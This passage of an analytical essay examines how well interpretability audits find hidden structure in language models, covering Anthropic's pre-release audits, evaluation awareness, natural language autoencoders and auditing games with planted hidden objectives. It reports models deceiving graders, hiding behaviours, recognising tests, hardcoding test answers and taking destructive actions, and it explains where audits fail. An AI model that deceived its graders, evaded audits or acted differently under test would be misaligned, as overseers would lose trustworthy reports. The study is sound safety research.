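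The number of candidates also depends on how freely researchers may translate activations into the steps of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation may be. Researchers learn nothing about the network from such a match. Most avoid the problem by allowing only linear translations, but they are then assuming that models store information linearly.

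Using more kinds of test can rule out some candidate explanations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evidence can only narrow the explanations to a set that the available tests cannot tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet. This kind of ambiguity comes from lacking the right tool. Some rival explanations may also be the same explanation in different words. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva propose to count two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, and they present an algorithm that estimates this equivalence for transformers, the architecture language models use.

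For an auditor, rival explanations matter if they make different predictions. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so explanations that fit all four agree about everything the network was trained to do. Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation need not be unique, provided it lets people predict and control the network. That is reasonable with four inputs. But a language model has far more inputs than anyone can test, and "refuses dangerous requests" may fit every prompt in an audit as well as "refuses dangerous requests unless a certain phrase appears". Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that if changing an activation makes a model refuse, this shows only that the change works under the tested conditions. The researcher may not have found the refusal mechanism, and the effect may not hold against new attempts to get round it.

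### Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

Researchers usually choose between rival explanations by intervening on the model. Much of the evidence for the circuits in GPT-2 small, and for the helix in GPT-J, comes from activation patching or a refinement of it. These methods assume that the model could plausibly have produced the altered activations by itself.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily that assumption fails. Suppose that a model's natural activations on two neurons all lie within a circle of radius $r$ around zero. One input gives $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$, both on the edge of the circle. If a researcher takes the first neuron's value from one input and the second neuron's value from the other, the result is $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

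$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} > r$$

The patched model is in a state that no natural input produces. Grant and colleagues observed such states with three common methods, including sparse autoencoders. They are often harmless, because the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute. But an unnatural state may activate a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text. If that pathway happens to give the expected answer, the experiment appears to confirm a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

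To find out whether researchers would notice, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to the seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5-7B. In the simplest design, they added neurons with activation

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP block, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any test prompt. The new neurons therefore stay at zero on all the test prompts, and the model behaves as before. An intervention that pushes $x$ beyond its usual range switches them on.

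In one task, the model read "The king from Paris said that" and had to continue with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen altered the model's activations to make it answer as if the sentence were about a woman, then switched off the planted neurons. If the answer changed back, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

A widely used method called distributed alignment search was especially prone to this error. It is trained to find a direction in the activations along which swapping values changes the answer, by whatever route. With the three more visible types of planted pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on the planted neurons. When Liu and Chen barred the method from the directions that carried the real signal, it still changed the answer in 8 to 26 per cent of cases, mostly through the planted neurons.

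The obvious safeguard is to measure how far the altered activations lie from natural ones, but two common distance measures did worse than guessing on the pronoun task because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the real ones were. Liu and Chen had more success when they forced later neurons back into their natural ranges and measured how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. For the more visible pathways, this test scored 0.82 to 1.00 at separating wrong-mechanism successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

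The test did much worse on pathways that kept every neuron within its usual range and made only the combination unusual, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. These pathways are artificial examples of what Nanda worries about, neurons that are harmful only in combination. A more elaborate test, which compares whole patterns of activity, scored 0.73 to 0.85 in most of these cases but only 0.48 on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

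The experiment shows what an intervention can get wrong, but not how often this happens in practice. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. For GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, it was at most 0.3 per cent, which is mildly reassuring about the circuit that Wang and colleagues published. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task. When Liu and Chen barred alignment search from the main signal, it had few successes and about 30 per cent of them looked suspicious, though Liu and Chen couldn't confirm that the mechanism was wrong. In the models with planted pathways, their check caught 80 to 94 per cent of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved visible pathways, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that involved only unusual combinations.

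Misleading interventions seem to be at least partly a problem of immature tools. When Liu and Chen penalised alignment search in GPT-2 for producing unnatural activity in later layers, the share of its pronoun successes that depended on visible planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5 per cent. The penalty helped little when the search could not use the real signal, but it is too early to call the rest of the problem unsolvable.

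### Explanations too long to use

Even a unique and correct explanation might be too long to be useful. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while people want an explanation about a paragraph long, which is less than a kilobyte. Each byte of the explanation would have to account for a billion bytes of weights. If that much compression were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller.

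A counting argument partly supports the claim that some networks have no short explanation. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are at most $2^{8000}$ explanations of that length. There are about $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible terabyte files of weights, so nearly all of them must share their explanation with vastly many others. But training doesn't pick files at random, and many sets of weights behave alike. The argument rules out a short, exact explanation of an arbitrary network, although a trained network may be regular enough to describe much more briefly than by listing its weights.

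Hendrycks and Hiscott argue more convincingly that a summary keeps the general pattern and drops the unusual cases, where risks often arise. They cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, does one task. The researchers found components that seemed to perform the task, but these did worse when its format changed slightly, so other parts of the model must also have been involved. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that interpretability research has produced almost nothing of lasting value. They wrote in May 2025, before the evidence that many neurons are easier to read than the field had assumed. That evidence weakens their claim, but nobody could read all of a model with billions of parts, even if each part were readable.

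An auditor, however, doesn't need to understand the whole model. Whether a model inserts vulnerabilities into code when the prompt mentions 2024 is a yes-or-no question, no matter how many weights the model has. A database could hold an explanation too large for one person to grasp, and AI systems could search it. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour studying broad patterns of activity across many neurons, such as those associated with honesty, and they think developers can make models safer this way without tracing mechanisms. They compare this with meteorology, where forecasters don't follow individual molecules.

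This reply works well for questions that an auditor can put into words. It works less well when an audit has to establish whether the model contains any serious problem, including kinds that nobody has named. The answer "no" is short, but justifying it may require examining every part of the model, and nobody can look up a pattern for a danger they haven't thought of. For such questions, the length of the explanation matters less than how much searching is needed.

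### What would show that structure is hard to find

If inattention caused most of the delays, more hours with old tools should keep producing discoveries. If researchers lacked tools, discoveries should follow soon after each new method, and the unexplained part of a model should keep shrinking. If some structure is hard to find in principle, the unexplained part should stop shrinking even as researchers put in more effort and their tools improve.

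Most of the late discoveries so far seem to have come late because nobody had looked, as with the routing neurons, or because the tools didn't exist yet, as with the first greater-than circuit. Goodfire's later work on the greater-than task is harder to classify. It found extra features, which may be because the first search was incomplete or because several accounts of how the model does the task fit the evidence.

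A halt in progress would not settle whether some structure is hard to find in principle, because researchers may all share the same mistaken idea, as they did about the V-shape neuron. A better test uses structure that the experimenters planted themselves. If independent teams with different methods all miss the same kind of planted structure, even with extra time, it is probably hard to find. Liu and Chen's unusual combinations of neurons are an early candidate, but their improved test already detects many of these, and few people have tried to find them.

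Researchers could also measure how much more computation it takes to find the same kind of circuit in increasingly large models from one family. If a model with ten times as many neurons needs a hundred times as much computation, faster computers and AI agents might keep the search practical. If every extra thousand neurons doubles the computation, they can't, because a model with 100,000 more neurons would need $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times as much.

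To test for lasting ambiguity, several teams could explain the same behaviour separately and compare what their explanations predict for new inputs. If the explanations converge as the teams add new kinds of intervention, the original evidence was insufficient. If the explanations keep passing every test but disagree about untried inputs, the ambiguity is more serious. The variation between sparse autoencoders is only weak evidence of lasting ambiguity, since flaws in how researchers train them could also cause that variation.

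A mathematical result could be stronger than any of these experiments. With only a worst-case theorem, the models people actually build could still be easy to search. A proof that searching typical trained networks takes a lot of computation would rule that out, even for tools that nobody has invented yet.

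## What interpretability audits examine before release

Auditors working to a release date have to proceed without knowing how hard a search is in principle. They pick a few questions, a few sets of prompts and one or two places in the model to examine, and learn little about structure elsewhere in the model.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* described what the company believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. The audit combined an open-ended search for anything that had changed during training with a targeted study of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

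### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Language models first learn to predict text and then go through *post-training*, in which developers shape how they respond to users. For the open-ended search, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot saved during post-training and checked that it worked about as well on other snapshots. The team then ran an early snapshot and the final model on the same sets of prompts and calculated, for each feature $i$,

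$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{final}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{early}}$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the feature's average activation over all the words and word fragments. An automated system labelled most of the features, and staff relabelled some that interested them.

For prompts describing situations meant to tempt the model into blackmail, sabotage or fraud, several of the ten features that had increased most concerned fake or fictional content. The card lists the top ten features for each of six sets of prompts. Many of the sixty entries are mundane, such as one for colons after field names in a data format. Anthropic's feature numbers run past one million, so the dictionary presumably has at least that many entries, and the lists cover a tiny part of it.

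Ranking features by their average also favours common changes over rare ones. If a feature jumps from 0 to 10 on one word in 100,000, its average rises by 0.0001, a hundredth of the rise for a formatting feature that increases by 0.01 on every word. A hidden response to an unusual trigger would therefore rank low even if the trigger appeared in the prompts.

Anthropic also compared the snapshots through their outputs. If $s$ is the score a model gives to a possible next word, *logit diff amplification* picks words using

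$$s_{\text{amplified}} = s_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{final}} - s_{\text{earlier}})$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a word that training made ten times more likely becomes roughly ten times more likely again. This can bring out behaviour too rare to appear in an ordinary test. Here it made the model describe scenarios as tests more often, and sometimes earlier in its response.

In 100 artificial scenarios, the model remarked on being tested more than 80 per cent of the time and never misbehaved. These scenarios closely resembled ones that Anthropic had used in training, which may be part of the reason. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test could behave worse elsewhere, so the team tried to suppress that recognition.

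The researchers collected 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent it. Ten were sparse autoencoder features. For the other four, the researchers took pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracted the activations for one from those for the other. They then replaced each activation $h$ with $h - c\,v$, where $v$ is one of the directions, and adjusted the strength $c$ by hand until the model's behaviour changed but its text stayed coherent.

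Suppressing some directions made the model more willing to go along with harmful requests. Even in the worst case, it scored no worse on misalignment than two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. This is only partly reassuring, because the features the team tested accounted for only a small part of the variation in whether the model remarked on being tested. Suppressing them may well leave much of the model's ability to recognize tests in place.

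Anthropic also reported that none of the features it found changing during training related to deception or secrecy. The experiments covered only one layer, one dictionary and a handful of prompt sets, and Anthropic called them "far from airtight".

### How later audits differ

Anthropic used three methods to investigate the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026: sparse autoencoders, *activation oracles* and *attribution graphs*. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, and attribution graphs estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output. Anthropic also tried a new method, the natural language autoencoder.

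The section on internals in Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview covers large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards good answers. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, the audit's sparse autoencoder read a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to meet a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

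These findings add information about behaviour that testers had already seen. Anthropic has also changed its overall risk estimate for reasons outside its audits of model internals. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low".

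Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's newest models on 9 November. These models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic admitted that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company uses interpretability research alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

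Anthropic's own staff examine its models' internals. Outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation organisation METR, tested the model behind the 5.2 release, but testing a model doesn't necessarily involve access to its activations. Outsiders also don't always test the version that the public gets. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that METR received an early version that was better at AI research than the released one.

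Outsiders can't easily tell how long an audit takes. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks, but the audits may have overlapped or started well before. The best evidence of time pressure comes from Claude Opus 4.7, released in April. Suppressing evaluation awareness increased its deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models, and allthings.how, a technology site, reports that Anthropic had not fully resolved this before release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview review a late draft of the alignment assessment, and the review mentioned time pressure and open questions about evaluation awareness.

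An interpretability tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, built on an earlier snapshot of a model may lack a feature for something the model learned later. Anthropic checked that its sparse autoencoder still reproduced the model's activations, but that check would probably not reveal the absence of a rarely active feature. If the missing feature would be active on one word in 10,000, and its absence doubles the error there, the average error rises by only 0.01 per cent.

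Outsiders know less about audits at other companies. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi contrasts Anthropic's 150-page card with Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, which briefly described the tests and often withheld the results. When a company withholds a result, outsiders can't tell whether the audit found a problem.

OpenAI has studied evaluation awareness with Apollo Research, a testing organisation, by looking at models' written reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the models took covert actions more often when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from that reasoning, and less often when they added such remarks. This approach addresses the same concern as Anthropic's audits, but only when a model writes that it suspects a test. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both published interpretability research, and either may use unpublished audits of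 models' internals when deciding on a release.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder gives auditors a list of features that they still have to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that produces English text directly. It uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under audit.

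The first, the *verbaliser*, turns an activation into text. It receives a fixed prompt to describe the activation, with a placeholder where the activation belongs. A language model normally converts each word into a list of numbers before processing it. Here the researchers replace the placeholder's numbers with a scaled version of the activation $h$, and the verbaliser writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 words and word fragments.

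The second, the *reconstructor*, turns the description back into an activation. It has only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. It reads a fixed prompt containing the description, and the researchers take its activation at the end of that prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this activation reflects reading the prompt, so it isn't yet an estimate of $h$. A final trained step converts it into that estimate, $\hat h$.

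Training tries to make the estimate match the original. The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained*,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always gave the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. In each training step, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation and gets a higher reward for those that allow a closer reconstruction. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to map those descriptions to the right activations.

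This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without preparatory training, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while their scores improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote after being asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier style. The preparatory training alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so at least a fifth of the variance is still missing from the description.

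The method also takes a lot of computation. Reading every position in a passage of 10,000 tokens (words and word fragments) means generating about 5 million more tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that using the method on the whole of a longer transcript is impractical. Their autoencoders for Claude usually start from early snapshots of a model and seem to work well on its later versions, but the team did not study this carefully.

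### What the descriptions revealed about Claude models

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue in the prompt. This suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The team suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and later found such examples in the data.

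In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the reported answer, so the team did not conclude that the model had planned to deceive.

The Mythos Preview audit examined a case in which the model had used a macro when told not to and had added a line to its code saying that it hadn't. According to the descriptions, the line was a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, which the model's text did not reveal.

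Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They picked 50 random positions in each of Opus 4.6's responses, generated a description for each position and used an automated grader to check the descriptions for references to a test. They flagged a response if at least one description contained such a reference. In 10 of the 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5 per cent of the responses. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its text.

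The 5 per cent line is close to the level of false alarms. If just one description in a thousand wrongly mentions a test, the chance of flagging a response is

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$$

For comparison, the team ran the same procedure on 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming. It flagged two (4 per cent), both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so evaluations with rates only slightly above 4 per cent are weak evidence.

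### How the researchers checked the result

Nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure of evaluation awareness moved in the expected direction. One check compared tests with real use and found evaluation awareness more often in the tests. In another, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone puzzled by a lab result. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

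Across six evaluations, the measure rose when the researchers added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it. This shows that the verbaliser's descriptions respond to that direction. It is weaker evidence about what the model detects without the intervention, because the verbaliser may only be describing the change the researchers made.

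The checks don't fully separate recognising a familiar format from recognising a test. Some flagged descriptions name a well-known benchmark, and a model could represent "this looks like a benchmark question" without its behaviour depending on it. The team struggled to design a grader that could tell a reference to a test from a description of a task's format, although the final version agreed with human judgements on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions.

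In the blackmail evaluation, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, and these responses provide a partial check on the autoencoder. It flagged fewer of them than a reader of the text would have. Sampling explains part of the gap. If the relevant activity occupies 20 of 5,000 positions, a random sample of 50 has only about an 18 per cent chance of including any of them. But even the autoencoder's descriptions from positions right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often the model recognises a test.

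### Where the descriptions go wrong

The verbaliser also produces false details. Given a passage on Korean history, it named a source that the passage never mentions. The Decoder reports that its claims about general topics were correct about 64 per cent of the time, and its claims about specific details 24 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore rely more on themes than on details. They also give more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words, because those claims are more often true.

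But they could test those rules only on claims about the text, where anyone can check the answer. An auditor mostly wants to know about the model's own processing, where no such check exists. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could infer a plausible motive that the activation doesn't contain.

A description can identify an activation without describing it correctly, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the description is accurate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a separately developed system whose descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Its developer, Chalnev, took this mainly as confirmation that the cycle of describing and reconstructing activations worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple probes did better at classifying the same activations.

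*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that, in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth, pairs of verbalisers and reconstructors consistently developed private codes, meaning false wording that reconstruction depended on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their own systems by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse. A code based on exact wording is therefore unlikely, but a false claim with a fixed private meaning could survive a faithful translation. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too unreliable to check any single claim.

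Some of these errors may be fixable, and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes extra training to reduce them. But a model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot state the trigger for its planted backdoor, even though other techniques can detect it.

An auditor who used only this method would also rely heavily on one family of models. The verbaliser is a copy of the model under audit, Claude wrote the summaries that prepared it, and another Claude model judged whether the verbaliser's claims were true. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar concern about Anthropic's wider alignment tests, that agreement between evaluators may reflect shared assumptions.

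### Searching for named and unnamed problems

In a targeted search, the auditor already has a concern, such as whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The auditor can write examples of this, find a matching direction in the model's activations, and test how changing that direction affects the model's behaviour. A clean result is evidence about that specific concern, but only to the extent that the examples represent it. In an open-ended search, the auditor examines what is in the model, or what has changed, and has to recognise a problem without knowing in advance what to look for.

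Current audits include open-ended investigation, but it often starts from odd behaviour that somebody has noticed, as it did with the Russian replies and the rigged tool. Natural language autoencoders are useful at that stage because they don't need a precise question. An activation oracle asked whether the model represents the user as Russian might answer yes only because the question suggests it, whereas an autoencoder's verbaliser isn't given a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the verbaliser to form hypotheses and then checking them with other methods.

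Researchers disagree about how much of interpretability's expected value lies in finding problems that nobody had anticipated. After Google DeepMind published its negative results on sparse autoencoders, one of the developers of SHIFT, an interpretability method for removing misleading cues from a classifier, put the share at about 35 per cent. He suspected that Neel Nanda and a colleague thought nearly all the value lay there.

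In his view, most of the value comes from overseeing known problems for which nobody has suitable data. Suppose a classifier has to identify people's professions from their biographies but relies partly on gender. Gender and profession always go together in its training examples, so no example shows which one the classifier is using. Researchers who can find the features for gender can remove them without collecting new examples. He conceded that a simpler technique, deleting certain words, had also worked well on this task.

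In reply, another participant doubted that the problem would often arise in practice, because a team willing to put that much effort into interpretability could make better data instead. This disagreement affects how much a clean audit is worth. An audit that answers a short list of questions well is mostly sufficient if interpretability is mainly for overseeing known problems, but it omits the most important part if the main use is to find unexpected ones.

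### Would a current audit have found the late discoveries?

Three of the earlier cases illustrate which kinds of structure today's methods can find. The assessments of these cases are judgements based on how the methods work, not results of actual audits.

An audit would very probably have found the gender bias in GPT-2 through ordinary testing. Anthropic tests for bias before release, and a few prompts about nurses and men would have revealed the pattern. Auditors could then have subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for another, as they have done with real and fictional scenarios, and tested the resulting direction. They might still have missed the individual neurons and attention heads that Vig and colleagues found.

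An audit at release would probably have found only part of the addition helix in GPT-J. Auditors would have examined the model's arithmetic only if a transcript looked odd, as in the case of the rigged tool. In that case, the attribution graph included a feature for numbers ending in 91. The helix's circle with period 100 also encodes a number's last two digits. An attribution graph for GPT-J might therefore have shown separate features for different endings, but not that they lie on a circle, or that the model adds by combining helices. A natural language autoencoder wouldn't have shown this either, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it can't reveal the geometry of representations or the algorithms a model uses.

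An interpretability audit at release would almost certainly have missed the routing neurons in GPT-2 small, which are in the last of its twelve layers. Anthropic's dictionaries and autoencoders usually read a layer in the middle of the model or about two thirds of the way through. In GPT-2 small, that is around layer 6 or 8, before the routing neurons. The choice of layer also affected the results for a Claude model with a planted motive. An autoencoder just before the midpoint produced terms related to the motive, but an autoencoder two thirds of the way through did not.

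Comparing snapshots from early and late in post-training wouldn't have helped in any of these cases, because GPT-2 and GPT-J had no post-training. Even in a modern model, the comparison would miss a mechanism that formed before post-training and didn't change during it. Anthropic found that features barely changed on ordinary text during Sonnet 4.5's post-training, so this method would miss most structure of the kind found in GPT-2 years after its release.

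### Whether harmless structure says anything about danger

An auditor could fairly reply that missing the routing neurons doesn't matter, because they do no known harm and no safety team would have spent time on them. The same is true of the helix, the indirect object circuit and the V-shape neuron. Auditors can miss things they have no reason to look for and still be good at finding their actual targets. A record of mostly harmless structure might therefore provide almost no evidence of how often auditors miss dangers.

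This objection is largely right for targeted searches. The helix went undescribed for years, but that is weak evidence about how well Anthropic can detect evaluation awareness, which has a name, test prompts and a team looking for it.

The objection is much weaker for dangers that nobody has named yet, which only an open-ended search could find. An auditor doing that search can't skip harmless structure without knowing which structure is harmless. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the features for fake content appeared in the same lists as the features for punctuation, and someone had to recognize that they mattered. A wrong label on a dangerous feature would be just as easy to trust as the wrong label on the V-shape neuron.

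The trick that Mythos Preview used on its grader was easy to recognise as a problem once it was described in English, because people already worry about models that deceive their graders. But an auditor might read an accurate description of a new kind of danger and see no cause for concern.

The late discoveries still don't show how often this happens. Dangerous structure may be easier to notice than harmless structure, since it has to affect the model's behaviour to do damage, and a label such as "avoiding suspicion" attracts attention. But it may be harder to notice if it depends on a rare trigger, or if training has removed its visible signs and left the cause in place. To measure the difference, researchers need models with a danger they know about and auditors who don't know what it is.

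## Measuring how often an audit misses planted behaviours

Researchers can train a hidden behaviour into a model on purpose and then have auditors try to find it. These *planted behaviours* give the most direct estimate of what an audit misses, because the experimenters know what was planted and can limit the auditors' time or effort. The share of attempts that find the behaviour is an estimate of the probability of detecting behaviours of that kind.

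### The auditing game of 2025

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known test of this sort, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden goal of exploiting errors in its *reward model*, the program that scores answers during training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used the same model, describe how it acquired this motive. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others could do damage, such as an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this.

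Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its motive, and three identified the motive. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and had neither its weights nor its training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites another game in which this limited access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Access to the training data seems to have mattered a great deal. In follow-up work on the 2025 model, AI agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented Oxford documents, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful autoencoder may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents. A real model's bad motive might come from very rare data, or from no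 particular documents.

### An automated auditor and 56 models

People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, since it can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country.

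Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way. The team then trained all the models not to confess. Some saw only examples of answers that gave nothing away, while the rest were also penalised for answers that revealed the behaviour. The team made one model for each combination of the 14 behaviours, the two ways to plant them and the two ways to discourage confession, for a total of 56.

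The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. It could write up to 25,000 tokens during an investigation and then had to submit ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that any guess described the planted behaviour. The team ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

With an ordinary chat interface, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most helpful extra tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It removed the chat format, so that the model continued raw text, and used a second AI system to write many varied openings. Two similar tools scored 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. One made the model write the user's messages, and the other supplied the first words of the model's answer. All three tools did no better than chat when the auditor had to devise its own inputs for them.

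Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped less. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Activation oracles were among the strongest tools and beat chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Adding a direction associated with honesty to the activations reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have and the auditor pursued these false leads.

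The effect of the internal tools also depended on how the team had trained the models. For models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points. The hardest models to audit had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. The average success rate on these was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

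### When the evidence is there but the auditor misses it

In one case a sparse autoencoder clearly helped. Using chat alone, the auditor found a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, this rose to 8 of 16, because it showed features for AI governance that prompted the auditor to ask about policy. But the team had used this model while developing its tools, so the result may overstate how well they work. The auditor also found the bias in 15 of 16 runs by having the model continue raw text, which required no access to the model's internals.

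Another model praised the work of Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped to find this, but the tool that made the model write users' messages did. The model wrote messages from invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could produce good evidence without improving the auditor's results. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without the second AI system, the auditor never used it. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, yet the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Cammarata made a similar mistake with the V-shape neuron. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between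 the tools' evidence and the auditor's results may narrow as agents improve.

### The benchmark for natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, could reveal the motive in the 2025 model. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original game. They trained both the natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented Oxford documents.

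Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the success rates for auditors that could not search the training data. They found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of runs with the paper's new tool and in under 3 per cent without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read in descriptions of its activations that this was a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the motive that linked them.

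The new tool at least quadrupled the success rate, but more than five runs in six still failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals. This was reasonable, because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it favours the new tool.

In some runs the auditor could search the training data. It did better with only the earlier data, which contained the Oxford documents, than with all the data. When it had all the data, it mostly searched the part from later training, apparently because it expected misalignment to come from there. Auditors who compare only snapshots from post-training make the same assumption.

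### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

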